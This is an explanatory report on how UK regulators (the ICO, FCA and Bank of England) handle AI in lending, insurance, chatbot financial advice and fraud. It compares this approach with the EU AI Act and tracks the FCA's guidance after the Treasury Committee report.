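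The law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) lists credit decisions, insurance pricing and fraud scoring among the uses the rules cover. The firm that makes the decision remains responsible for it, even if another company built the model. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The main weakness is that the four safeguards do not apply if an employee genuinely reviews the application, because the decision is then not solely automated. In the 2024 survey, firms described only 2% of their AI use cases as fully autonomous, which suggests the rules would cover very little. But firms' descriptions may be wrong. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO studied recruitment and concluded that there was often no meaningful human involvement,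 although many employers said their software merely supported human decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently. If lenders are like these employers, far more customers have these rights than lenders think. Under the draft guidance, human involvement means actively reviewing the decision before it takes effect, and a routine signature does not count.

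Customers can also use these rights only in their own cases. A person can make the lender reconsider her case, but the lender may still refuse her. If its forecast was accurate, as in the example of the 200 borrowers, there may be nothing to correct. And no individual complaint will reveal that a lender turns away 40% of one group and 15% of another.

### The code of practice

In June 2025 the FCA and the ICO published a joint statement after a meeting with financial firms. The firms had said that no particular regulation was an obstacle, but that they wanted to know "what good looks like", according to Slaughter and May's *Using AI in financial services*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that some were also hesitant to use other companies' AI tools because they were unsure who would be accountable for the decisions. The regulators announced a statutory code of practice on AI and automated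 decision-making.

The ICO is writing this code and calls it "our" code in its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), though people sometimes describe it as a joint code. It will apply to every industry. The ICO originally promised it within a year, with practical guidance on explainability, bias and redress, as Pinsent Masons' *UK AI code to facilitate automated decision making* reported at the time.

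No code appeared that year. The regulations requiring the Information Commissioner to produce one came into force only on 12 May 2026, after ministers laid them before Parliament on 21 April, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). In the spring, the law firm Burges Salmon expected publication later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026). By August, Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Once it does, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when enforcing the law, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance.

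The ICO was still collecting material for the code in the autumn. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence on AI agents, partly to inform the code, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the ICO described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

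Finance may not be an enforcement priority either. The ICO's three priorities for AI are the development of foundation models, automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and facial recognition by the police. Arnold & Porter expects these areas to attract more proactive scrutiny, while scrutiny of other uses is more likely to depend on complaints. Relying on complaints works poorly for lending and insurance, because customers who do not know that a model was used to refuse them, or why they were refused, have little basis for a complaint.

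## What are the risks of chatbot advice and AI-assisted fraud?

Someone who loses money by following ChatGPT's advice usually has no regulated firm to complain to, unlike an applicant whose bank turns down a loan. The committee treated this as a separate consumer harm. The other remaining consumer harm was fraud, where criminals use AI to deceive people and banks use it to catch the criminals.

### Which advice the FCA regulates

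Parliament and the government decide which financial activities need FCA authorisation, and the FCA calls this boundary its perimeter. The main list of these activities is in the Regulated Activities Order 2001. According to Chambers' *Financial Services Regulation 2025*, the general test is whether a firm carries on an activity of a specified kind, by way of business, in relation to a specified investment. The list includes advising an investor on whether to buy or sell a particular investment and advising a borrower on a particular mortgage. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators with digital responsibilities, tells businesses that they must work out for themselves whether they need authorisation.

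Suppose a man with £20,000 asks a chatbot what an ISA is (an individual savings account, in which savings and investments grow tax-free). An AI that explains this is providing information, as Davies notes in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*. If he then gives his age, salary and debts and asks which fund to buy, and the chatbot names one, its answer looks much more like advice.

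The FCA nevertheless treats both answers as outside its regulatory perimeter if they come from a general-purpose chatbot. In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA said that users of tools such as ChatGPT and Claude are not receiving regulated advice, and that these tools "aren't set up" to help with financial decisions. A chatbot that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably does fall inside the perimeter. The FCA did not list chatbots under the report's heading "changes needed to our perimeter", and said its focus was on helping consumers understand what it regulates and what it doesn't.

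The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's reading. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, he describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice and argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". His objection has some force, because the law defines an activity, and a chatbot that tells a user to sell a named fund seems to be carrying out that activity, whatever its maker built it for. Sheldon Mills, the executive director who led the FCA's 2026 review of AI in retail finance, accepted that personal recommendations from a chatbot could blur the boundary, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. He recommended that the FCA examine the question within three to six months.

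Three protections depend on this boundary. An authorised adviser must find out about a client's finances, aims and tolerance for risk, and recommend something suitable. If the advice was bad, the client can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If the firm has collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) may pay instead. The man who bought a fund on ChatGPT's suggestion has none of these protections. If an authorised adviser had recommended the fund and ignored his debts, he would get compensation, though a fall in the fund's value would not be enough on its own.

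A bank is responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers, even if the chatbot runs on the same model as ChatGPT. The bank must also comply with the Consumer Duty and needs permission before the chatbot can recommend investments, so it has a strong reason to restrict the chatbot to safe, general answers. OpenAI has less reason to restrict ChatGPT, so customers may well find the unregulated chatbot more helpful.

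### How well chatbots answer UK money questions

In September 2025 the consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, as Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*. The researchers worked from a UK location and used a clean browser each time. Which? experts then marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility.

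The researchers put a deliberate mistake in one question, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. The mistake was realistic, since people who need help with ISAs are quite likely to get the allowance wrong.

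Which? published another test in summer 2026, this time putting 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. The scores below are percentages, and those for 2025 come from TechRound.

| Tool | 2025 test, overall score | 2026 test, overall score | 2026 test, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 |
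| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 55 | not tested | not tested |

Three-quarters of the subjects in the first test had nothing to do with money, so the lower scores in 2026 don't show that the tools got worse. The 58% for accuracy is an average mark, not the share of answers that were right. A tool could score 58% by getting every answer a little over half right, or by getting most answers right and the rest badly wrong. The second tool would be more dangerous, because its good answers would encourage people to trust it.

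Some of the errors in 2026 could have been expensive. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. The main rate for higher earners rose that month from 20% to 24%, so a higher earner who relied on the old rate would set aside £400 too little for a taxable gain of £10,000 on shares.

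The answers about travel insurance may have been the most harmful. The researchers asked about cover for existing medical conditions without mentioning that they were in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is American practice. UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who had heart trouble a year ago might therefore not declare it, and find out only after making a claim that the policy doesn't cover it.

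Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests, with ChatGPT's search function switched on, had produced different results. Both points are reasonable, though many people use the free version with its default settings. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.5 in its response, whereas it had described GPT-5 as its latest default model when responding to the 2025 test. The two tests are therefore evidence about the free products available at the time, but only weak evidence about paid versions or later models. Current models may well make fewer errors with out-of-date tax rates, since a model that searches reliably can look up the current ones. It is less clear that a better model would fix the insurance error, because the question didn't specify the user's country.

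The credit company Zable ran a smaller test in 2026. According to IFA Magazine's *Over 3 million Brits turn to AI for financial planning advice*, Claude passed six of nine UK questions, Gemini three, ChatGPT two and Grok none. Several answers recommended American products such as 401(k) pensions. The ranking deserves little weight because the test had only nine questions and Zable gains publicity from the result. But Which? found the same confusion between countries, so that problem is probably real.

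Which? also found that the chatbots did some things well. They scored highest on paying off debt, how equity release works and the value of the state pension, all subjects with clear answers that are easy to find online. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, three of the five chatbots asked about both salary and deposit before answering.

### Who asks, and what they would do otherwise

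Estimates of how many people use AI for money matters vary a lot with the question asked. Lloyds' 2025 Consumer Digital Index found that 56% of UK adults, about 28 million people, had used AI for financial advice in the previous year, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*. In the 2025 Which? survey, only 17% said they relied on it. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a savings account would probably be counted in the first figure but not the second, so the Which? figure is the better guide to how many people a wrong answer could hurt.

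Many users overestimate their protection. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% wrongly believed financial information from AI was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the FSCS if things went wrong. Yet 73% knew AI could be inaccurate, so the warnings about mistakes that most chatbots already display don't address the main misunderstanding. The percentages may not hold for older people or those not interested in investing.

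Regulated advice is not a realistic alternative for most of these people. Only about 9% of consumers receive it, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*. The others can ask relatives, search the web, watch influencers or do nothing. Someone who does nothing and leaves £10,000 in an account that pays no interest when others pay 4% loses £400 a year, the same as the tax error above. A chatbot that persuaded them to switch would have helped them, even if it missed the best rate.

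Neither Which? test put the same questions to a relative, an influencer or a human adviser, so the tests show that chatbots make mistakes, but not that people who use them end up worse off. Chatbots are probably good for learning what a pension or an equity release loan is, but poor for finding a current rate, a tax limit or a particular product.

The government and the FCA have tried to narrow the gap in advice through targeted support, which began in April 2026. It lets authorised firms make suggestions to groups of customers with similar characteristics, without fully assessing each customer. Before the scheme began, an article for PubAffairs, a network for people who work in public affairs, argued that it overlooked the many consumers already using AI on their own. The article also warned of a new inequality, in which only people who can afford advice would have someone to hold accountable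 for it, while others would rely on chatbots.

The Investing and Saving Alliance (TISA), a membership body for the savings and investment industry, told the committee that AI search engines had created a "wild west". Finextra's *Tisa calls on UK regulators to clamp down on AI search engines* reports that TISA wanted the FCA and the Treasury to bring these search engines under regulation. It also wanted help for regulated firms to offer their own AI tools, with better access to customer data. TISA's members would benefit from both changes, since they compete with free chatbots that don't bear the cost of regulation. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it gave TISA less reason to consider the possible side effects. If an AI company needed FCA authorisation to answer money questions, it might stop answering them, and many of its users would again have no help.

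Before the inquiry, the Financial Inclusion Centre and the Finance Innovation Lab, a charity that campaigns for a fairer financial system, had called for a precautionary approach to AI across finance. The Centre's *AI in financial markets and services* summarises their 2023 report. Precaution usually means acting before there is proof of harm. The case for it is stronger for a lender's decisions, which customers can't avoid, than for a chatbot they choose to consult. The financial advisers' professional body, on the other hand, saw no need for AI-specific regulation. Its policy director, Matthew Connell, argued in CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services* that good governance and processes could address the risks.

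Bad advice can also lead people towards dishonest businesses. When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund in the 2025 test, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to commercial refund companies alongside the government's free tool. Which? said these companies were notorious for high fees and that it had heard of some submitting fraudulent claims.

### What AI changes about fraud

AI lets criminals run old types of fraud more cheaply and more convincingly. A language model can write fluent messages in any language and adapt them to each target, so bad spelling is no longer much of a warning sign. Voice cloning can imitate a relative or a company director, and fake video can show a celebrity recommending an investment. Criminals also use AI to produce false documents or images of people who don't exist, in order to pass identity checks. If a bank is deceived into opening an account, the account may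 then receive money from victims elsewhere.

AI may help fraudsters more by lowering the cost of scams than by improving their quality. Suppose a scam takes an hour of conversation with each target, the hour costs the fraudster £15, and one target in 200 sends £2,000. The average return is £10 per target, so the fraudster loses money. If software handles most of the conversation and the cost falls to £1, the fraudster makes £9 per target. The scam would still be profitable if only one target in 1,000 paid, because the average return would be £2. Criminals can then afford long conversations with people who are much less likely to fall for the scam.

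There is some evidence that scam attempts have increased. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software, found a 62% rise in attempts in 2025 across nine UK financial institutions. It gave the figure in a foreword, written jointly with another vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance's own count of cases in which customers lost money after authorising a payment rose by only 7%. One would expect this gap if attempts had become cheap and mostly failed. It could also mean that the software had become better at spotting attempts, and BioCatch has a commercial interest in reporting a large increase.

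### How much of the loss is due to AI?

UK Finance's members recorded about 4.1 million cases of payment fraud in 2025, with losses of £1.28 billion, up 4% on the year before. Most cases were unauthorised, meaning someone other than the customer made the payment, usually with stolen card details. Losses from these fell 5% to £703 million. All the increase came from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, where criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves. APP losses rose 19% to £576 million.

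Nobody knows what share of this fraud involved AI. UK Finance classifies fraud by type of scam and where it began, and doesn't publish a category for AI. Victims often could not tell whether AI was used, since a good voice clone sounds like the real person. Even if investigators found that a criminal had used AI to write a message, one written without AI might have worked just as well. The City AM headline *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* goes well beyond the data. The article treats the fact that two-thirds of APP cases began online as a sign of AI, but people were losing money to online scams long before chatbots existed.

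The breakdown of the figures doesn't show a simple link to AI either. Voice cloning ought to help most with impersonation, yet losses to criminals posing as banks or the police fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. Losses to fraudsters posing as company executives also fell, to £5.6 million. Losses grew in scams where the victim knowingly pays for something that turns out to be worthless or not to exist. Investment scams alone cost £221.5 million, a record. AI could well have contributed through fake endorsements and sustained online conversations, but these scams can take years to come to light, so some of the scams behind the 2025 losses began well before that year.

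Total losses were also slightly lower than the £1.31 billion lost in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, even without adjusting for inflation. This is good evidence that AI has not yet caused a very large increase in losses. AI could still have had an effect, because banks have improved their defences since 2021 and losses might have fallen much further without AI.

People who work on fraud disagree about how much has changed. Payment Expert's *Fraud fight 'unwinnable' without global action, industry leaders warn* (2026) reports that speakers from the fraud prevention body Cifas and the payments company Wirex, at an industry event in February 2026, said defences could not cope with AI-enabled identity fraud, social media scams and money laundering through recruited accounts. Banks quoted in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) were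 less alarmed, saying that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and was growing roughly in line with Open Banking payments. Their evidence was anecdotal and covered only one kind of payment, but they had less to gain from raising alarm than a company selling fraud defences.

### How banks use AI against fraud

UK Finance gave the committee a list of current AI uses that began with fraud detection, according to Financial Institutions News' *UK Finance feeds back on use of AI* (2025). A detection system typically compares each payment with the customer's past behaviour and with known frauds, then gives it a risk score. Some also analyse how customers use their device, since hesitation or unusual typing can suggest that someone is coaching them over the phone. If the score is high enough, the bank delays the payment, shows a warning or calls the customer.

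Because fraud is rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it would catch 90 of the 100 frauds and flag 9,999 honest payments. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be a real fraud. If the bank blocked every flagged payment, it would stop thousands of people from paying a deposit or a bill on time, so it has to let some suspicious payments through.

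Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. UK Finance doesn't separate the contribution of AI from that of passcodes, staff and older software. Authorised push payment (APP) fraud is harder to detect because the real customer makes the payment from their own phone. Investment scams are especially hard to detect because they often begin with small payments that look normal, and a victim who trusts the fraudster will probably ignore a warning.

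### Who reimburses the victims?

Banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for authorised push payment (APP) fraud in October 2024. Its rules initially capped each claim at £85,000 and split the cost equally between the bank that sent the money and the one that received it. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, but it should find negligence harder to prove when the fake voice or document is more convincing.

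UK Finance said that victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the reimbursement scheme in its first year. But over the whole of 2025, banks returned only 61% of the money customers lost to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, or £354 million of £576 million, mainly because many losses fall outside the scheme. Which? pointed out that the scheme excludes international transfers and transfers between accounts at the same bank, and that fraud through both had risen sharply.

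Computer Weekly reported that the regulator put refunds under the scheme at £173 million. If that was 88% of the losses covered, the scheme covered only about £197 million, roughly a third of a year's authorised push payment (APP) losses. The estimate is rough because the scheme's first year ran from October and UK Finance counts by calendar year. But it suggests that much of what banks refunded in 2025 was outside the compulsory scheme, and that customers had a much weaker claim to that money.

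UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute to the cost, since 66% of APP fraud cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text. This would save its members money, but there is a good argument for it, because a social media company can remove a fake investment advert before anyone sees it, while a bank gets involved only when the victim is ready to pay. In one trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a large platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

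## Do existing rules already cover AI, as the regulators say?

The FCA and the Bank of England argue that their existing rules already cover AI, because the rules set out the results firms must aim for and who must answer for them. They want most financial regulation to apply in the same way whatever technology is involved. For example, a bank that has to refund a scam victim owes the same amount whether the criminal cloned a voice with AI or was a good mimic. At the end of 2025, the regulators were still resisting calls for a separate AI rulebook, according to the law firm BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*.

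### The case for rules about results

The basic argument for relying on existing rules, as Jonathan Hall of the FPC gave it to the Treasury Committee, is that firms and customers know what the regulators expect, and those expectations stay the same when a firm changes its technology. He thought this was especially valuable while the technology was so uncertain. The approach also avoids having to define AI, a term that some firms had interpreted very broadly in the 2024 survey.

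The other main argument is that rules written for AI would date quickly. David Geale of the FCA said that when regulators get too prescriptive, "that is where we miss things". His colleague Jessica Rusu said the FCA could have written an AI rule that it would now be thinking about changing. Her example was credit, where a regulator might once have wanted to keep AI out of decisions. She said the FCA had since seen "many compelling examples" of customers who did better with it, though she did not describe any. She also said the Senior Managers Regime had "enough regulatory bite that we don't need to write new rules for AI", as quoted in The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services?*.

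The regulators' position is mainstream. The law firm HFW notes in a briefing that in 2024 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, advised governments to regulate AI by outcomes. TRAIS (2025), a research project of British and Indian lawyers and technologists, told the committee that financial regulators around the world had been moving from detailed rules to outcomes for some time. It also cited the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, as saying that worries about accountability, transparency and data security are not new in finance. But the institute thought high-risk uses of AI might need their own guidance.

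Hall said that "technology agnostic is not technology blind" and that the Bank did not have to stay agnostic. Rusu would not rule out new regulation in the future.

Geale could also point to a case in which the FCA had used existing rules to take enforcement action against a firm in the high-cost, short-term loan market, because the firm did not adequately understand what was happening inside its algorithm. The Labour MP John Grady asked whether the regulators had ever stepped in over a firm's management of AI. As of October 2025, Geale knew of no such case.

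### One wrong refusal under both regimes

A hypothetical online lender receives 100,000 applications a year. Its AI system estimates income from bank transactions and treats the largest regular payment each month as the applicant's monthly salary. It therefore estimates that a care worker paid £500 a week earns £500 a month, when she earns about £2,170, and refuses her. The system should approve 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants paid weekly, but it approves only 600.

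Geale told the Treasury Committee that the Consumer Duty requires a firm to decide who a product is for and what should happen to those customers, test whether it does happen, and keep the evidence. If the results are wrong, the FCA expects the firm to put things right first and then deal with the cause. This lender would need to find the 600 people, reconsider their applications and correct the income estimate, and it could not blame the software or the company that sold it.

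The Duty doesn't entitle anyone to a loan, so one mistaken refusal probably isn't a breach. A breach is more likely if the lender never checked for a foreseeable error, or noticed the error and carried on. Rusu said that a firm using AI for credit decisions should record which variables best predicted the result and make sure the decisions matched its expectations. Similarly, HFW says that when personalised products exclude customers, a firm's obligations are the same whether a person or a machine made the decision.

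All this depends on whether the lender can see the bad outcome. Its accounts show borrowers who default, but not rejected applicants who would have repaid. If the lender should have approved 60% of all applicants, the error lowers its approval rate to 59.4%, which could easily look like normal variation. The lender would notice the problem only if it looked separately at applicants paid weekly, whose approval rate has halved, and the Duty does not specifically mention that comparison.

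The FCA would find the error even harder to spot. Geale conceded that his staff would probably miss a rogue piece of data, and said they would look for unexpected outcomes and trends instead. He mentioned complaints and ombudsman cases among the indicators, but few of the 600 would complain, because few would know what had gone wrong. The Duty clearly applies to the care worker's case, but it doesn't specify which check by the lender would have helped her.

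The 600 refusals also raise the question of who is accountable under the Senior Managers Regime. The regulators see no need for a dedicated AI post. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the chief operations officer will often be responsible for the technology, and the chief risk officer for risk controls. But the manager who runs lending is responsible for what happens to loan applicants and is unlikely to avoid that responsibility by blaming the other two, so all three could face questions about the same model.

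None of them is automatically liable, however. The FCA can act against a manager who failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent a breach. Under its guidance, the FCA also looks for "personal culpability", meaning conduct that was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard.

The head of lending is probably exposed to action if they approve the system after a pilot that happened to include only people with monthly salaries, and never ask who was in it. If they instead ask for results by type of employment, get a reassuring but mistaken answer from a competent team, and order monthly checks, they probably aren't exposed, although the care worker has lost just as much.

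### Can a manager answer for a model that nobody understands?

Innovate Finance, a trade association for financial technology companies, argued that managers cannot show that they understand and control risks, as the regime requires, because AI models lack explainability. Geale told the committee that "I did not understand it" is no defence. He said a manager should understand either the system she is using or the result she wants from it.

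The first half of this only restates the liability, which doesn't resolve Innovate Finance's complaint that some models make the standard very hard to meet. The alternative he offered, understanding the intended result, is more helpful. It suggests that a manager can answer for what a model is meant to do and what it does without being able to follow its calculations. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England described supervision in much the same way. He said the Bank can't check every position in a trading book, but it can check the framework around the book.

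Hall gave examples of how a firm might control a model. It can limit what the model may do, test it for surprises, compare it with a simplified version of itself, examine which features drive its results, and install a kill switch. The lender in the example could run its old scorecard alongside the new system and send staff every case on which they disagreed. Staff would probably have noticed the care worker's wages within a week or two.

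Some of these tools are less dependable than they sound. TRAIS cited a 2024 mathematical result by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. On some questions about how a complex model behaves, several popular methods of this kind can do no better than random guessing. TRAIS concluded that nobody can attribute a complex model's decisions to particular features. That goes a bit too far, because rerunning the model with changed inputs, as in Sandra Wachter's counterfactual explanations, can still work. But a manager who relies on a chart of "top factors" may overestimate how well she understands the model.

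Hall said that where a risk is material, understanding has to be almost full, but he also said that no one fully understands these models. Together, the two statements come close to ruling out opaque models for the most important jobs. That might be a sensible rule, but neither he nor the other witnesses stated it. He also didn't say whose risk counts. Six hundred wrong refusals would barely affect a large bank's balance sheet, but some of the applicants might have needed the loan to keep a car they rely on for work.

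Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder hypothetical case for the "reasonable steps" standard. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after being advised that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can entirely prevent this. She puts imperfect safeguards in place. Customers now wait two days for a decision instead of a month, and 95% of them get the same result as before. For the other 5%, which would be 1,000 people if there were 20,000 customers, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

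The firm sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but calls the matter "arguable" under the current regime. A law firm that advises financial companies is likely to be sympathetic to the manager, but the example shows that neither the general guidance nor the old enforcement cases settle how much known error a manager may accept in exchange for a benefit to everyone else. The answer might depend on how often staff used to get the same decisions wrong, or on how bad the worst failures are.

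Geale told the committee that under the regime "somebody is on the hook". This is true in the sense that somebody has to answer the regulator's questions, but it doesn't mean that anyone will face a penalty. His reply to Innovate Finance is therefore only a partial answer. A manager can meet the standard without seeing how the model works internally, but in October 2025 managers had no AI-specific guidance on how much testing would be enough.

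### Does the uncertainty hold firms back?

The committee complained that this lack of clarity leaves firms to work out for themselves how general rules apply to AI. This takes time and adds legal fees, and some firms may decide not to use AI at all.

The regulators already knew about the first complaint. The Bank and the FCA's 2023 summary of responses to a discussion paper showed that firms wanted to know what bias and fairness mean under the Equality Act and the Consumer Duty, according to TRAIS. In the 2024 survey, firms again named uncertainty about the Consumer Duty as one of the main regulatory constraints. Lewis Silkin's *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (2025) reports that firms also told the FCA that ambiguous governance frameworks might be stopping them from innovating.

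The second complaint came mainly from industry and its lawyers. The law firm Burges Salmon told the committee that the regulatory environment "may limit braver adoption" until the overlaps and inconsistencies were resolved, and The Stack quotes evidence of a "chilling effect on high-end AI adoption". Both quotes are about more ambitious uses of AI. The rules plainly aren't deterring the industry from using AI in general, since 86% of surveyed firms were using it by 2026.

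Firms do not appear to be widely alarmed about the FCA in particular. In the 2024 survey of 118 firms, 20% named FCA rules as a constraint on adopting AI and 33% named data protection, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA blog Tech, trust and teamwork* (2025). Consistent with this, firms later told the FCA and the ICO that no particular regulation stood in their way.

Geale took the same caution as evidence that the regime was working. He thought firms were adopting AI carefully because "the buck stops with an individual". He and the industry could both be right. The regime is working if a manager delays a credit model because nobody has tested it for bias. But if she shelves a well-tested model because her lawyers can't tell her what "reasonable" means, customers may lose something useful and gain no protection. The surveys count both managers as constrained by regulation, so they can't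 show which case is more common.

### What the committee asked for

The Treasury Committee wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to AI and did not recommend an AI-specific regime. The regulators' best argument, that detailed AI rules go out of date, therefore does little to weaken its recommendation. The MPs accepted that it was hard to write prescriptive rules for such a fast-moving technology, but they objected that firms were getting "little practical clarity" about what the existing rules meant for AI.

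TRAIS illustrated what was missing with a 2007 statement from the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, on software that monitors transactions for money laundering. The Authority expected the people operating such a system to be able to explain why it had made a particular recommendation. That demand is clear, but it doesn't tell a firm what would count as an explanation when the model's reasoning is opaque. Firms also have to give customers relevant information about the use of their data. TRAIS asked whether this includes explaining an AI system's decision and, if so, how much explanation is enough. The FCA could answer these questions without writing a new rule.

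Linklaters was less keen on new AI guidance. It argued that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime already come with extensive rules and guidance, and that firms would in effect have to treat any new guidance as rules. The second concern has some merit, because compliance departments will probably turn a list of good practices into a list of requirements. But firms without guidance also write such lists, often with expensive help, and each has to guess what the FCA wants. The FCA can also revise guidance much faster than Parliament can amend a statute.

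The PRA had already shown that a regulator can be more specific without writing rules for one technology. Its 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23, contains five principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models. A bank should keep a list of its models and rank them by importance and complexity. It should put the board and a named senior manager in charge of the framework, and build and test models properly. People independent of the developers should validate each model, and the bank should restrict or withdraw any that perform badly. Opaque models should get closer scrutiny because they count as more complex.

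The regulators cite SS1/23 as one of the existing frameworks that cover AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard. In its reply to the committee, the Bank said it had written the principles in SS1/23 for any technology but had deliberately included factors relevant to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank planned to build on them in 2026.

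Independent validation is the part of SS1/23 that would help the care worker most. Before the system refused anyone, a validator would ask how it estimates income and whether it does so correctly for different kinds of applicant. But her lender may not have to follow SS1/23, which applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. That leaves out insurers, many smaller banks and lenders that aren't banks. SS1/23 is also mainly meant to keep banks sound, and a bank can turn away many good customers without getting into financial difficulty.

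### What the EU does instead

The European Union chose to legislate. Its AI Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, as the trade body Leaseurope explains. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not for car or home insurance.

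The Act allows high-risk systems that meet its requirements. The company that supplies a credit-scoring system must manage its risks, examine the data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The lender that uses the system has duties too, including human oversight. The rule Rusu imagined, a complete ban on AI in credit decisions, is therefore much stricter than the EU's.

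The Act would give the care worker two protections that the UK regimes don't state explicitly. The system's data would have to be suitably representative of the people it will assess, which should prompt someone to ask about weekly wages. She could also ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if an employee had made the final choice. The safeguards in UK data protection law don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved. But the Act has no equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime, so it would not make a named executive accountable for the refusal.

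None of these high-risk requirements was in force for credit or insurance in early December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The EU published the change on 24 July.

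The requirements do not apply to systems already on the market before the new date until their design changes significantly. A French bank could therefore keep using a largely unchanged 2026 credit model into the 2030s without meeting them. This gives firms an incentive to keep older models, which may well be less accurate or less fair than newer ones.

The EU's delay gives the UK regulators some support. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) partly attributes it to difficulties with technical standards. These standards are supposed to turn the Act's general demands into requirements that an engineer can check, so even detailed law seems to need much more detail before firms can use it. But the EU kept credit scoring on the high-risk list when it moved the date, so the delay is evidence that AI law is slow to take effect, not that the EU was wrong to single out lending.

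The same amendment also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system. They must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would do, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Cuatrecasas notes that the provision does not oblige anyone to look for bias. But an explicit permission like this might reassure the British bankers who, as Galina Andreeva told the committee, would not dare to ask their customers about such things.

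## What has the FCA told firms since the report?

The committee wanted practical guidance on AI from the FCA by the end of 2026. On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. It has made no new rules for AI and says it will not make any. Lawyers disagree about how much in the examples is new to firms.

### The reply in April

The FCA's reply to the committee, published on 16 April, mostly described work already under way. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the FCA pointed to a year of discussions with firms, its services for testing AI, and its 2024 AI Update, which explained how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI. The AI Update was a weak answer to the committee's complaint that firms had "little practical clarity", because it had been available for well over a year when the committee complained.

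The FCA also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content. That may make chatbots safer, but the Act does not let someone who followed a chatbot's bad investment tip go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for compensation.

The FCA accepted that firms needed more help. After the committee reported, it promised further guidance, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in an analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). It decided to give this guidance as examples, and on 14 May it reopened its AI Input Zone, an online survey, to collect them. Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) explains that the FCA wanted specific cases, and views on what allows firms to develop and deploy AI.

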